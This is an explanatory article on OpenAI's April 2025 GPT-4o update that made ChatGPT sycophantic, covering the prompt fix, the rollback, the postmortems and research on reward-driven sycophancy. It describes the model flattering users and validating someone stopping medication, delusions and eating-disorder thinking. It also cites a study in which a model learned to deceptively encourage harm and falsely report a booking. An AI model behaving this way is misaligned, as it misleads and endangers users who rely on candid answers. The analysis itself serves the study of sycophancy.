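# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy update, from prompt fix to full rollback

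## What was GPT-4o, and how could OpenAI change its behaviour after release?

GPT-4o is a large language model from OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. To correct this, the company first edited the standing instructions that ChatGPT places before every conversation. Within about a day, it began restoring an earlier version of the model instead. It then published two accounts of the failure, in which it conceded gaps in its testing and in the review that led to the launch.

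### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) explains that the "o" stands for "omni" because the model accepts any mix of text, audio, images and video. A year later, it was the model most people got when they opened ChatGPT. Free users had it by default up to a daily limit, after which ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI was keeping this arrangement that May. Paying subscribers could choose other models.

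According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two postmortems, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That figure covers all of ChatGPT, so somewhat fewer people used GPT-4o, though OpenAI gave no breakdown. GPT-4o had the same default personality for all of them unless they had written custom instructions, and OpenAI conceded in the postmortem that no single default could suit everyone.

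GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT until August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced it. Many users objected, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within about a week. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

OpenAI released a succession of models under the name GPT-4o. Its second postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), counts five major updates since launch that focused on personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists six GPT-4o updates, in August, September and November 2024 and in January, March and April 2025, so the count of five may leave out the April update.

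The entries vary in how clearly they explain what changed. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote that users tended to prefer the new version, but that it could not say exactly how the responses differed because measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. In January 2025 it mentioned more emoji, and in March it called the model more intuitive and collaborative. Someone who used "GPT-4o" in February and again in late April had used different models under the same name, and might have had only a line or two explaining the difference.

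### Changing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine what it tends to say, in what tone, and when it disagrees. Changing them means deploying a different model, even if the name in the menu stays the same. OpenAI produced new weights for its GPT-4o updates by post-training, the stage after a base model has been built, which shapes how the assistant answers.

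Post-training at OpenAI begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the developer gives the model a prompt and scores each response it writes with several reward signals. Training then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. According to OpenAI, the signals are meant to measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules, and whether users like it.

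The weight given to each signal matters as much as the signals themselves. OpenAI has not published its formula, but the simplest way to combine scores is a weighted sum. As an invented example, suppose reply A is correct but long, and scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.3 for brevity. Reply B is short but has a small error, and scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and brevity 0.2, A gets 0.86 and B gets 0.66, so training favours the correct reply. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.78, so training favours the reply with the error, even though neither signal has changed and nobody has decided that errors are acceptable.

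For each update, OpenAI tests many minor adjustments to the training process separately, combines the promising ones into a single model, and evaluates that model before launch. A tendency the model learned in training is spread across a very large set of numbers, its weights, so an engineer can't remove it by deleting a line. The usual ways to get rid of it are to train the model again or to go back to a set of weights that lacks it.

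### Changing the instructions

The other way to change the model's behaviour is to edit the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Users do not normally see this prompt, but Willison (2025) posted a comparison of ChatGPT's prompts from before and after the April fix. They included plain English sentences about how the assistant should adapt to a user's tone.

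OpenAI routinely edits its models' system instructions. On 12 May 2025 it changed GPT-4o's instructions so that the model would call the image generator when a user wanted a picture, and in January 2026 it changed a later model's instructions to make its default personality more conversational. Neither edit required retraining.

A system prompt works because the model has learned to follow instructions. The model reads the prompt along with the user's message, and its weights determine what it does with both. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, gave system messages the highest authority, above anything an outside developer or user might write. But the model follows that ranking only as well as training has taught it to. If training has also given it a strong tendency to do the opposite of what an instruction says, the instruction and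 the tendency compete in every reply.

| | Edit the system prompt | Deploy different weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast: someone rewrites text | Slow if the weights are new; about a day for OpenAI to restore an existing version |
| Reach | Conversations in the product that uses the prompt | Every product that runs those weights |
| Reversibility | Put the old text back | Redeploy the old weights, if the company still has them ready to serve |
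| Effect on what the model has learned | None | Replaces it |

A rollback (replacing a deployed version with an earlier one) can take longer than editing a prompt, even though restoring old weights involves no training. OpenAI's rollback took around 24 hours, which the company attributed to keeping the service stable and avoiding new problems across the deployment. It had pushed the prompt change late on a Sunday night to reduce the harm quickly.

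OpenAI had offered the March version of GPT-4o to outside developers as well as in ChatGPT. But the April update went only to ChatGPT at first, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), so an edit to ChatGPT's prompt could in principle reach everyone using the updated model.

Neither method can undo past conversations, so a better model on Tuesday did not help a user who had acted on bad advice on Saturday.

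### Sycophancy, and the rule against it

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user with flattery, agreement or validation at the expense of honesty or the user's interest. Suppose a user with two months of savings and no customers asks whether it is a good plan to hand in her notice on Friday and sell hand-painted phone cases full time. A candid reply might say, "The designs may well sell, but you have no evidence of that yet, and two months is short. Could you take orders in the evenings first, and decide how many sales would justify leaving?" A sycophantic reply might say, "What a brave move! Most people never back themselves like this, and your passion is exactly what will make it work."

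The second reply contains almost nothing that a fact-checker could mark as false, but it leaves out the savings and the missing customers, the two facts that bear on her decision. The candid answer is still friendly. A check on factual accuracy could pass the second reply, which makes sycophancy awkward to test for.

Sycophancy includes more than flattery. A model can also encourage a user's anger at a colleague or confirm a user's suspicion. OpenAI said that after the April update the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

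OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy. The version of the Model Spec in force during the episode, dated 11 April 2025, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under that section, the facts in an answer to an objective question should not vary with how the user phrases the question, and the assistant should not change its position just to agree. On matters of judgement, such as a request for criticism of someone's work, it should act as a "firm sounding board" and not hand out praise. The rule dates from at least February, when The Decoder reported the same wording in an expanded Spec that OpenAI had published.

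The examples in the Spec set a fairly high standard. In one, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. OpenAI marks a warm, specific and entirely complimentary reply as a violation because it doesn't mention that the poem breaks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The approved reply is just as warm but does mention it. A neighbouring rule on honesty also forbids white lies, such as assuring a user who has cheated on his girlfriend that she is sure to forgive him.

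OpenAI placed its rule against sycophancy at "user" level, so a user or an outside developer can switch it off by explicitly asking. For example, the model may give only encouragement to someone who says they want that.

Publishing a rule does not change how a model behaves, however. OpenAI still has to reward the right behaviour in post-training or restate the rule in a system prompt. The company acknowledged in the Spec that its production models did not yet fully follow the Spec. It explained in the first postmortem that it teaches models to apply the Spec's principles partly through users' ratings of replies, but in April 2025 the mix of rewards worked against the rule.

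### Safety arguments, and three ways to respond when something goes wrong

Any release rests on reasons for thinking it safe. In safety-critical industries, engineers write these reasons down as a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. "Safety argument" is a looser term for the claims and evidence a developer relies on, whether or not anyone has set them out formally. For example, a lift manufacturer claims that its lift can carry eight people, and the evidence is that the cable held three times that load and the brake stopped a full car at top speed. If the owner later fits a different brake, the claim may still be true, but the brake test no longer supports it. AI systems also change after release, and *Lessons from External Review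 of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) calls for developers to maintain a safety case throughout a system's life, state the conditions under which it stops being valid, and treat a model update as grounds for reassessment. That is a lot of work for a product that changes every couple of months, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a basic mismatch between the pace of AI development and the rigour that assurance documents require.

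OpenAI's two postmortems mention no formal safety case for the April update. In September 2026, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described such documents as an aspiration, and only for its most advanced training runs. OpenAI did base the release on test results that it considered good enough.

If the lift starts to lurch with the new brake, the engineer can adjust the brake until the lurching stops, which corrects the symptom. The owner can refit the old brake, which withdraws the new version. An inspector can also re-examine the reasons for the release by asking why the new brake passed its tests, and perhaps discover that they all used an empty car. Someone responsible for the lift could well do all three, and it would be odd to only adjust the brake if nobody knew why the lift was lurching.

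Editing a language model's system prompt usually treats a symptom, unless the prompt itself caused the fault. Returning to earlier weights withdraws the whole update, which has the practical advantage of removing any fault it introduced without anyone having to diagnose it first. But rolling back the April update to remove its flattery also meant losing the improvements OpenAI had advertised, in solving science and mathematics problems and in deciding when to save memories.

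Re-examining the reasons for the release changes nothing for users immediately, but it affects how far anyone should trust the other two remedies, editing the prompt and restoring the earlier version. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation aimed at sycophancy in April 2025, so good results on its existing tests could not show that an edited prompt had solved the problem or that the earlier version was free of it.

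## What happened between 24 April and 2 May 2025?

ChatGPT users had the full April update for about three days before OpenAI began to remove it. OpenAI's second postmortem gives the dates of the company's actions. The most reliable dates for the public statements come from posts that news sites embedded or quoted at the time, because several articles got the order or timing wrong.

| Date (2025) | OpenAI's actions | Public statements |
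|---|---|---|
| Thu 24 April | Starts releasing the update | |
| Fri 25 April | Completes the release | Altman announces it, then agrees that it "glazes too much"; McLaughlin asks for feedback |
| Sat 26 April | Monitors usage and feedback | |
| Sun 27 April | Pushes the prompt fix late at night | Altman calls recent versions "too sycophant-y and annoying" |
| Mon 28 April | Starts the rollback at night | McLaughlin describes the prompt fix as a first fix |
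| Tue 29 April | Completes the rollback, free users first | Altman reports progress; first postmortem |
| Fri 2 May | | Second postmortem |

### The launch

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the update on X on Friday 25 April. In the post, which Neowin embedded, he said only that OpenAI had "improved both intelligence and personality". Aidan McLaughlin, who works on model design there, wrote the same day that he found the model "super engaging" and invited feedback. He also said that OpenAI had never shipped an update to the main GPT-4o line so fast. The update came four weeks after the March version, half the previous interval, but OpenAI's release notes list one shorter gap, between August and September 2024.

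In its notes for 25 April, OpenAI described "subtle changes" to the way the model responds that would make it more proactive and better at steering conversations towards productive outcomes, but did not mention warmth, praise or agreement. OpenAI published no benchmark results with the update, and later said it had not announced the change proactively because it expected users to find it fairly subtle.

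The first complaint came in less than ten minutes. According to Peters's Verge article, *OpenAI undoes its glaze-heavy ChatGPT update*, an X user told Altman that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Altman soon replied, "yeah it glazes too much" and "will fix". (In internet slang, to glaze someone is to praise them excessively.) PC Gamer (2025) embedded the reply, dated 25 April.

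So Altman had publicly agreed with the complaint two days before OpenAI says the problem became clear. But the user had said "lately", and the update had been reaching people for only a day, so the remark may have referred to earlier versions too. Al-Sibai wrote in *Tone Shift* that users had been complaining about the chatbot's positivity for weeks.

### The replies that users shared

Over the weekend, X and Reddit users posted many screenshots of ChatGPT's praise. A single screenshot is weak evidence because it seldom shows the user's custom instructions, the memories ChatGPT had stored or the earlier conversation, all of which can affect a reply. The same message can also produce different replies, because the model generates text partly at random.

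In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, the journalist Goldman (2025) recalled asking ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline. The answers became increasingly effusive, calling her material "amazing" and "a game-changer" and praising her "great instincts". She admitted that this felt good until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her an idea was second-rate.

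Some of the replies were funny. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Willison (2025) preferred a Reddit post about a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick", which ChatGPT had called "absolutely brilliant". According to the post's title, ChatGPT also advised investing $30,000 in the business. The poster shared the prompt so readers could try it themselves.

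Another user told ChatGPT that they had diverted a runaway trolley to save a toaster, sacrificing three cows and two cats. CNN (2025) quoted a screenshot on X in which ChatGPT answered that the choice was not "wrong", just "revealing". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) credited the example to Mashable and said only that the chatbot "appeared" to reassure the user.

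Two replies about medication were more worrying, and they are easy to confuse. In the first, a Reddit user described telling ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them and honoured their journey. CNN quoted a fuller version of the user's message, which also mentioned a "spiritual awakening". OpenAI declined to comment on the case, according to Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. Neither outlet reported repeating the exchange with ChatGPT.

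The second came from @AISafetyMemes, an X account that often criticises AI, and VentureBeat (2025) printed it in full. The message plausibly imitated a psychotic delusion. Its writer claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, who they believed were responsible for radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT replied "good for you" and said it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

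Del Valle reported in *New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman* that an editor at The Verge typed in the same text and got a more measured answer, but did not say when the editor tried it. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, so the editor may have been testing a different set-up. Even with the original prompt, one measured reply would not show that the screenshot was fake. The Verge's test therefore neither confirms nor refutes the exchange.

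Del Valle also described a screenshot in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful". Nolan (2025) cited the same exchange in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*. After the rollback, CNN's Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god, and it answered that there was no evidence that any human is a literal deity. This is only slightly reassuring about the restored version, because Stewart asked a question, whereas the earlier user had asserted a belief. It also can't establish whether the screenshot was genuine.

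Some people deliberately tried to get dangerous replies. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, credits Bloomberg with an exchange in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including one about "the clean burn of hunger". Someone who was really ill could have typed the same words. VentureBeat relayed one X user's claim that screenshots showed ChatGPT endorsing terrorism, but didn't say whether it had checked the claim.

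OpenAI confirmed that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so the general complaint doesn't depend on any one of these screenshots. Neither postmortem includes a figure for how often such replies occurred.

### How OpenAI noticed

OpenAI learned of the problem after the launch, largely from its users. It monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days after the release, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It has not said which signals led it to that conclusion, or how much weight it gave public complaints compared with its own data.

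Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for three days in November 2023, warned that developers were tuning models to please people at all costs. Clément Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, reposted a Reddit complaint and wrote about the risk of manipulation. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) embedded an X post from 27 April in which a user asked when OpenAI would be "pulling the plug" on the new version.

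An X user whose post VentureBeat reprinted said that their sister, who had no technical background, was finding it hard to trust ChatGPT, and that the model was also ignoring custom instructions. This is one person's report, and nobody seems to have tested it. If the model was ignoring custom instructions, that was a bad sign for OpenAI's next step, which was to add more instructions.

OpenAI probably learned little about the most serious conversations from its internal monitoring. Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues at The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They found that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

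In March, Altman and other leaders had already received a surge of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few of his lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails had brought the new behaviour to the company's attention. Some of the behaviour therefore predated the April update.

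### From the prompt fix to the rollback

On Sunday 27 April, Altman posted that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". The phrase "last couple" includes at least one update before the April one. He said some parts of the personality were very good, and he promised fixes "asap", some that day and others that week. In reply to a user who wanted the old personality back, he wrote that OpenAI would eventually need to offer several options.

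Later coverage disagreed on the date of the "sycophant-y" post. Del Valle and Live Science gave Sunday 27 April, and VentureBeat, writing on Monday, placed it late the previous night. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) dated it to a Friday, perhaps by confusing it with the "glazes too much" reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) covered it in an update dated 28 April, by which time it was already Monday in Europe. Nolan wrote that Altman's next announcement, on Tuesday, came "hours later", but it came more than a day later.

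OpenAI released the prompt fix late on Sunday night, adding an instruction to avoid sycophantic flattery. The next day McLaughlin called this "our first fix" on X. He blamed a system message for unintended behaviour at launch and said the company had "found an antidote". He said GPT-4o should already be "slightly better" and would keep improving through the week.

Neither man had mentioned a rollback, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update and return to the March version. OpenAI says it started the rollback on Monday. Both accounts can be true if the decision came a day before the work. The prompt fix would then have been a stopgap from the beginning, which is how OpenAI later described it, according to Willison. McLaughlin's post reads more like an announcement of the first of several repairs. Perhaps he did not know of the decision,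 or could not yet talk about it.

On Monday the teams that work on ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled thinking they needed to solve the problem "frickin' quickly". The rollback began that night.

Altman announced the rollback on Tuesday 29 April, in a post that Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduced. OpenAI had finished restoring the earlier version for free users and hoped to finish for paying users later that day. Engadget reported that everyone had the earlier version by late Tuesday. A paying subscriber who received the update on the first day could therefore have used it for about five days, the last two with the edited prompt. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI withdrew the update after just 48 hours, which is too short by any reckoning.

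Reports also differ over which version OpenAI restored. OpenAI called it "the previous GPT-4o version", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as the late-March release, known internally as GG. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead names a model from November 2024. OpenAI's release notes show two GPT-4o updates between that model and the April update, so the March version fits OpenAI's description better.

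### The two postmortems

OpenAI published its first postmortem on the same Tuesday. In it, the company said it had put too much emphasis on short-term feedback and admitted "we fell short". The post refers to "last week's" update but gives no day-by-day account and doesn't mention Sunday night's prompt fix. Willison thought the post was relatively thin, but he found it notable that a fault in a chatbot's personality had made it onto OpenAI's news page at all. Several journalists had already contacted him about the story.

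In a release note dated 29 April, OpenAI said it had reverted the update because of "overly agreeable responses (sycophancy)". The release notes have no entry for the prompt fix, although two weeks later OpenAI did log a change to GPT-4o's system instructions about image generation. Someone relying on the notes would conclude that the model had gone straight from the April update back to the earlier version.

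OpenAI published a second, much longer postmortem on Friday 2 May. It described how it trains and reviews its models, explained why it had launched this one, and listed the changes it planned. It also gave a dated timeline, which the first postmortem had left out, that included the prompt fix.

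## What made the update flatter its users?

OpenAI traced the flattery to how it had trained the April update. It gave two explanations in three days, and the second was more specific and more complicated than the first.

### OpenAI's two explanations

On 29 April, OpenAI blamed the flattery on short-term feedback and said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, someone may enjoy hearing that a business plan is brilliant but regret it six months later, and a rating collected on the day would record only the enjoyment. OpenAI said it would revise how it collects feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

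In its postmortem of 2 May, OpenAI named several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI didn't say what the primary signal measures, how much influence it lost, or how more recent data could have contributed.

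The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different lessons. Better feedback should fix the problem if short-term feedback caused it, but if the cause was a combination of changes that each looked harmless, OpenAI could collect perfect feedback and still fail to foresee the effects of the next combination.

The two postmortems are also hard to reconcile on user ratings. In April OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, but in May it presented the signal as new. Willison (2025) was surprised that this appeared to be the first time the ratings had influenced the model in this way, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. Perhaps the company had used them less directly before, for example to choose training conversations, but neither postmortem explains the difference.

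OpenAI called the May account an "early assessment" and hedged it with "may" and "likely". In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI teams had examined the update's components and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This supports what the May account said about user feedback, but it is still OpenAI's view of its own model, and the article doesn't settle whether memory or fresher data played any part. The obvious test would be to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and compare how much each version flatters users, but neither postmortem reports such a test.

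### How a flattering reply can win

An invented example shows how changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose a model is trained on a primary signal and user feedback, and a user asks for its opinion on a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9.

Call the share of the total weight that goes to user feedback *w*, so that the primary signal gets 1 − *w*. Then:

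- the candid reply scores 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- the flattering reply scores 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The flattering reply wins when 0.5 + 0.4*w* is greater than 0.8 − 0.4*w*, which means when *w* is greater than 0.375.

Now suppose user feedback starts with no weight, and engineers propose three changes that each move 0.15 of the total weight towards it.

| Changes adopted | Weight on user feedback | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
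|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candid |
| Any one | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.56 | Candid |
| Any two | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.62 | Candid |
| All three | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.68 | Flattering |

An engineer who tests the changes one at a time, or in pairs, will find nothing wrong. Each change shrinks the margin in favour of candour, but nobody will notice unless they measure it. The example simplifies a good deal. In particular, memory and fresher data probably did not act by changing the weights in a sum.

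Training can turn a small lead, such as the flattering reply's 0.06, into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its replies. In this version, training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

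To continue the invented example, suppose the model could give only these two replies and flattered 20% of the time before training. With all three changes, it would flatter about 31% of the time after a mild push (β = 10) and about 83% of the time after a harder push (β = 50). With only two changes and the harder push, it would flatter about 1% of the time. So a third change of 0.15, no larger than the two before it, could take the model from almost never flattering to usually flattering.

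### What approval training does to a model

This can apply to GPT-4o only if users' ratings favour flattery, and researchers had evidence of that well before April 2025. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, studied 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the reply they preferred. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but every feature's effect was small (about 6% at most), and people also favoured truthful replies.

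The team then studied the preference model for Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot. A preference model learns to predict which replies people will like, and its score serves as a reward signal. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that endorsed them with replies that corrected them. The preference model scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still won 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts, so these figures show how well a polished falsehood can score, not how often one would win in ordinary use.

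Optimizing for that preference model's scores had mixed effects. Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to whether users said they liked a piece of writing as Anthropic trained it with reinforcement learning, which is close to what GPT-4o did in April 2025. But when the researchers used the same scores to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies from another model, two other kinds of sycophancy decreased. Claude 2 was somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the earlier stages of training probably contributed.

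The closest precedent for OpenAI's new signal is an experiment on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. They had other language models play users and rate its replies, trained it on the ratings, and repeated the process. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded encouragement. In another setting, it learned to claim it had booked a flight when the booking had failed.

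In a further experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change. Filling up to three-quarters of the training data with safety examples did not help much.

The study by Williams and colleagues involved no real people, and user ratings had much more influence on its training than a single extra signal would have had at OpenAI. It therefore shows what training on thumbs ratings can do when little else counters them, which is a reason to take seriously OpenAI's remark that its primary signal had been weakened.

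*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from real thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude. The researchers found that people favourably rated conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, at least in the short term. They warned that training on such ratings could create bad incentives.

People also seem to rate candid assistants lower. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed their opinions with one of several versions of an AI assistant. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.76 for an objective version and 4.41 for the ordinary one, while average trust was 3.73 and 4.26. The versions designed to be sycophantic did not score higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because it was already quite sycophantic. If ChatGPT's users are similar, training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would push the model away from candour,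 but wouldn't necessarily reward the most extreme praise. This is consistent with many users disliking the update's excesses.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, is the strongest challenge to the simple explanation that models learn flattery because people like it. The researchers graded replies in three public collections of human preferences, then subtracted how often the preferred reply was less agreeable than its rival from how often it was more agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' replies, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases in which the user was right, so agreeing wasn't sycophantic.

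But the averages hide large differences. When a user made an unfounded moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Of the three collections, Chatbot Arena is the most like ChatGPT's thumbs data, since its ratings come from ordinary users judging replies as they chat. So the small averages are less reassuring for OpenAI than they first appear.

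John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply (quoted in Lambert, 2025, *Sycophancy and the art of the model*). Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture. A rater who shares the user's mistake will tend to favour a reply that repeats it, so users might be worse judges than outsiders. Every thumbs-up in ChatGPT comes from the person who asked. None of these studies has tested the idea directly.

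Shapira and colleagues tested whether existing reward models favor agreement. They used a large set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several new replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions as the number of replies grew, and fell on the rest. This may be why other experiments have had such mixed results, since the same reward can reduce sycophancy on some topics while increasing it on others.

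Approval training doesn't always do much harm. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) compared feedback on 100 poems from Openchat-3.5 and Starling-LM, a version of the same model trained with RLHF. RLHF had made the model only slightly more sycophantic. But Starling's reward model learned from data generated by a language model, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of training on real users' ratings.

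*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) puts less blame on approval. It attributes factual sycophancy to a more general habit of revising answers in light of whatever the conversation contains, with too much weight on the user's view. The evidence is that models also shift towards opinions attributed to other sources, especially ones described as reliable. This plausibly explains why a chatbot abandons a correct answer under pressure, but it explains unprompted praise for a journalist's outline less well. A long-standing habit also can't by itself explain why GPT-4o became so much worse in a single week.

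A change in post-training can explain a sudden shift in sycophancy. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found a small group of components in Google's Gemma-2-2B that carry a signal that a statement is false. Disabling them raised how often the model agreed with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on factual statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey also compared two versions of Meta's Llama that differ only in their post-training and found the newer one about ten times less sycophantic. A model's deference can therefore change a great deal while its knowledge stays the same, which would explain how the April update could improve at science while becoming less able to disagree with users.

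### Memory, personality, return visits and the system prompt

OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory lets ChatGPT use facts about a user and material from past conversations in its replies. Willison, who was already suspicious of the feature, saw this as partial confirmation. Lambert pointed out that such an effect is hard to test because a developer has to invent many users with different histories and can never cover them all.

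Bhattacharjee and colleagues later wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into unjustified agreement, each from an invented person, and gave them to 14 models, including GPT-4o. When they put a one-paragraph profile of the person directly before the message, the rate of unjustified agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) to 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of a different person had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. The effect was weaker when a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message.

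This makes a broader effect of memory more likely than OpenAI's statement suggested. It doesn't show that memory caused the April problem, since the researchers used synthetic people with short, tidy profiles, and ChatGPT's memories are messier. Memory could also worsen the effect of a thumbs signal. The model in the Williams experiment needed cues to tell which users would reward harmful encouragement, and memory supplies such cues.

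The personality OpenAI wanted may also have been a cause. In the first postmortem, OpenAI wrote that it had designed ChatGPT to be useful, supportive and respectful, and that these qualities can have unintended side effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show how this could happen when a language model does the grading. They asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised replies that challenged the user.

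The researchers then trained versions of a small Llama model on 20 such sets of instructions and on 20 opposite sets that played the same values down. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, against 36.9% for those trained to suppress it. Supportiveness produced the largest gap, 6 points. The effects are modest, and the researchers chose the values because they were likely to cause trouble. OpenAI has not said whether it used graders of this sort for the April update.

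*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) includes many comments from people who thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose to keep users coming back. Lambert disagreed, calling the episode a simple training and evaluation error. He reported that leading people who train model behaviour at several AI companies were not thinking about user retention at all.

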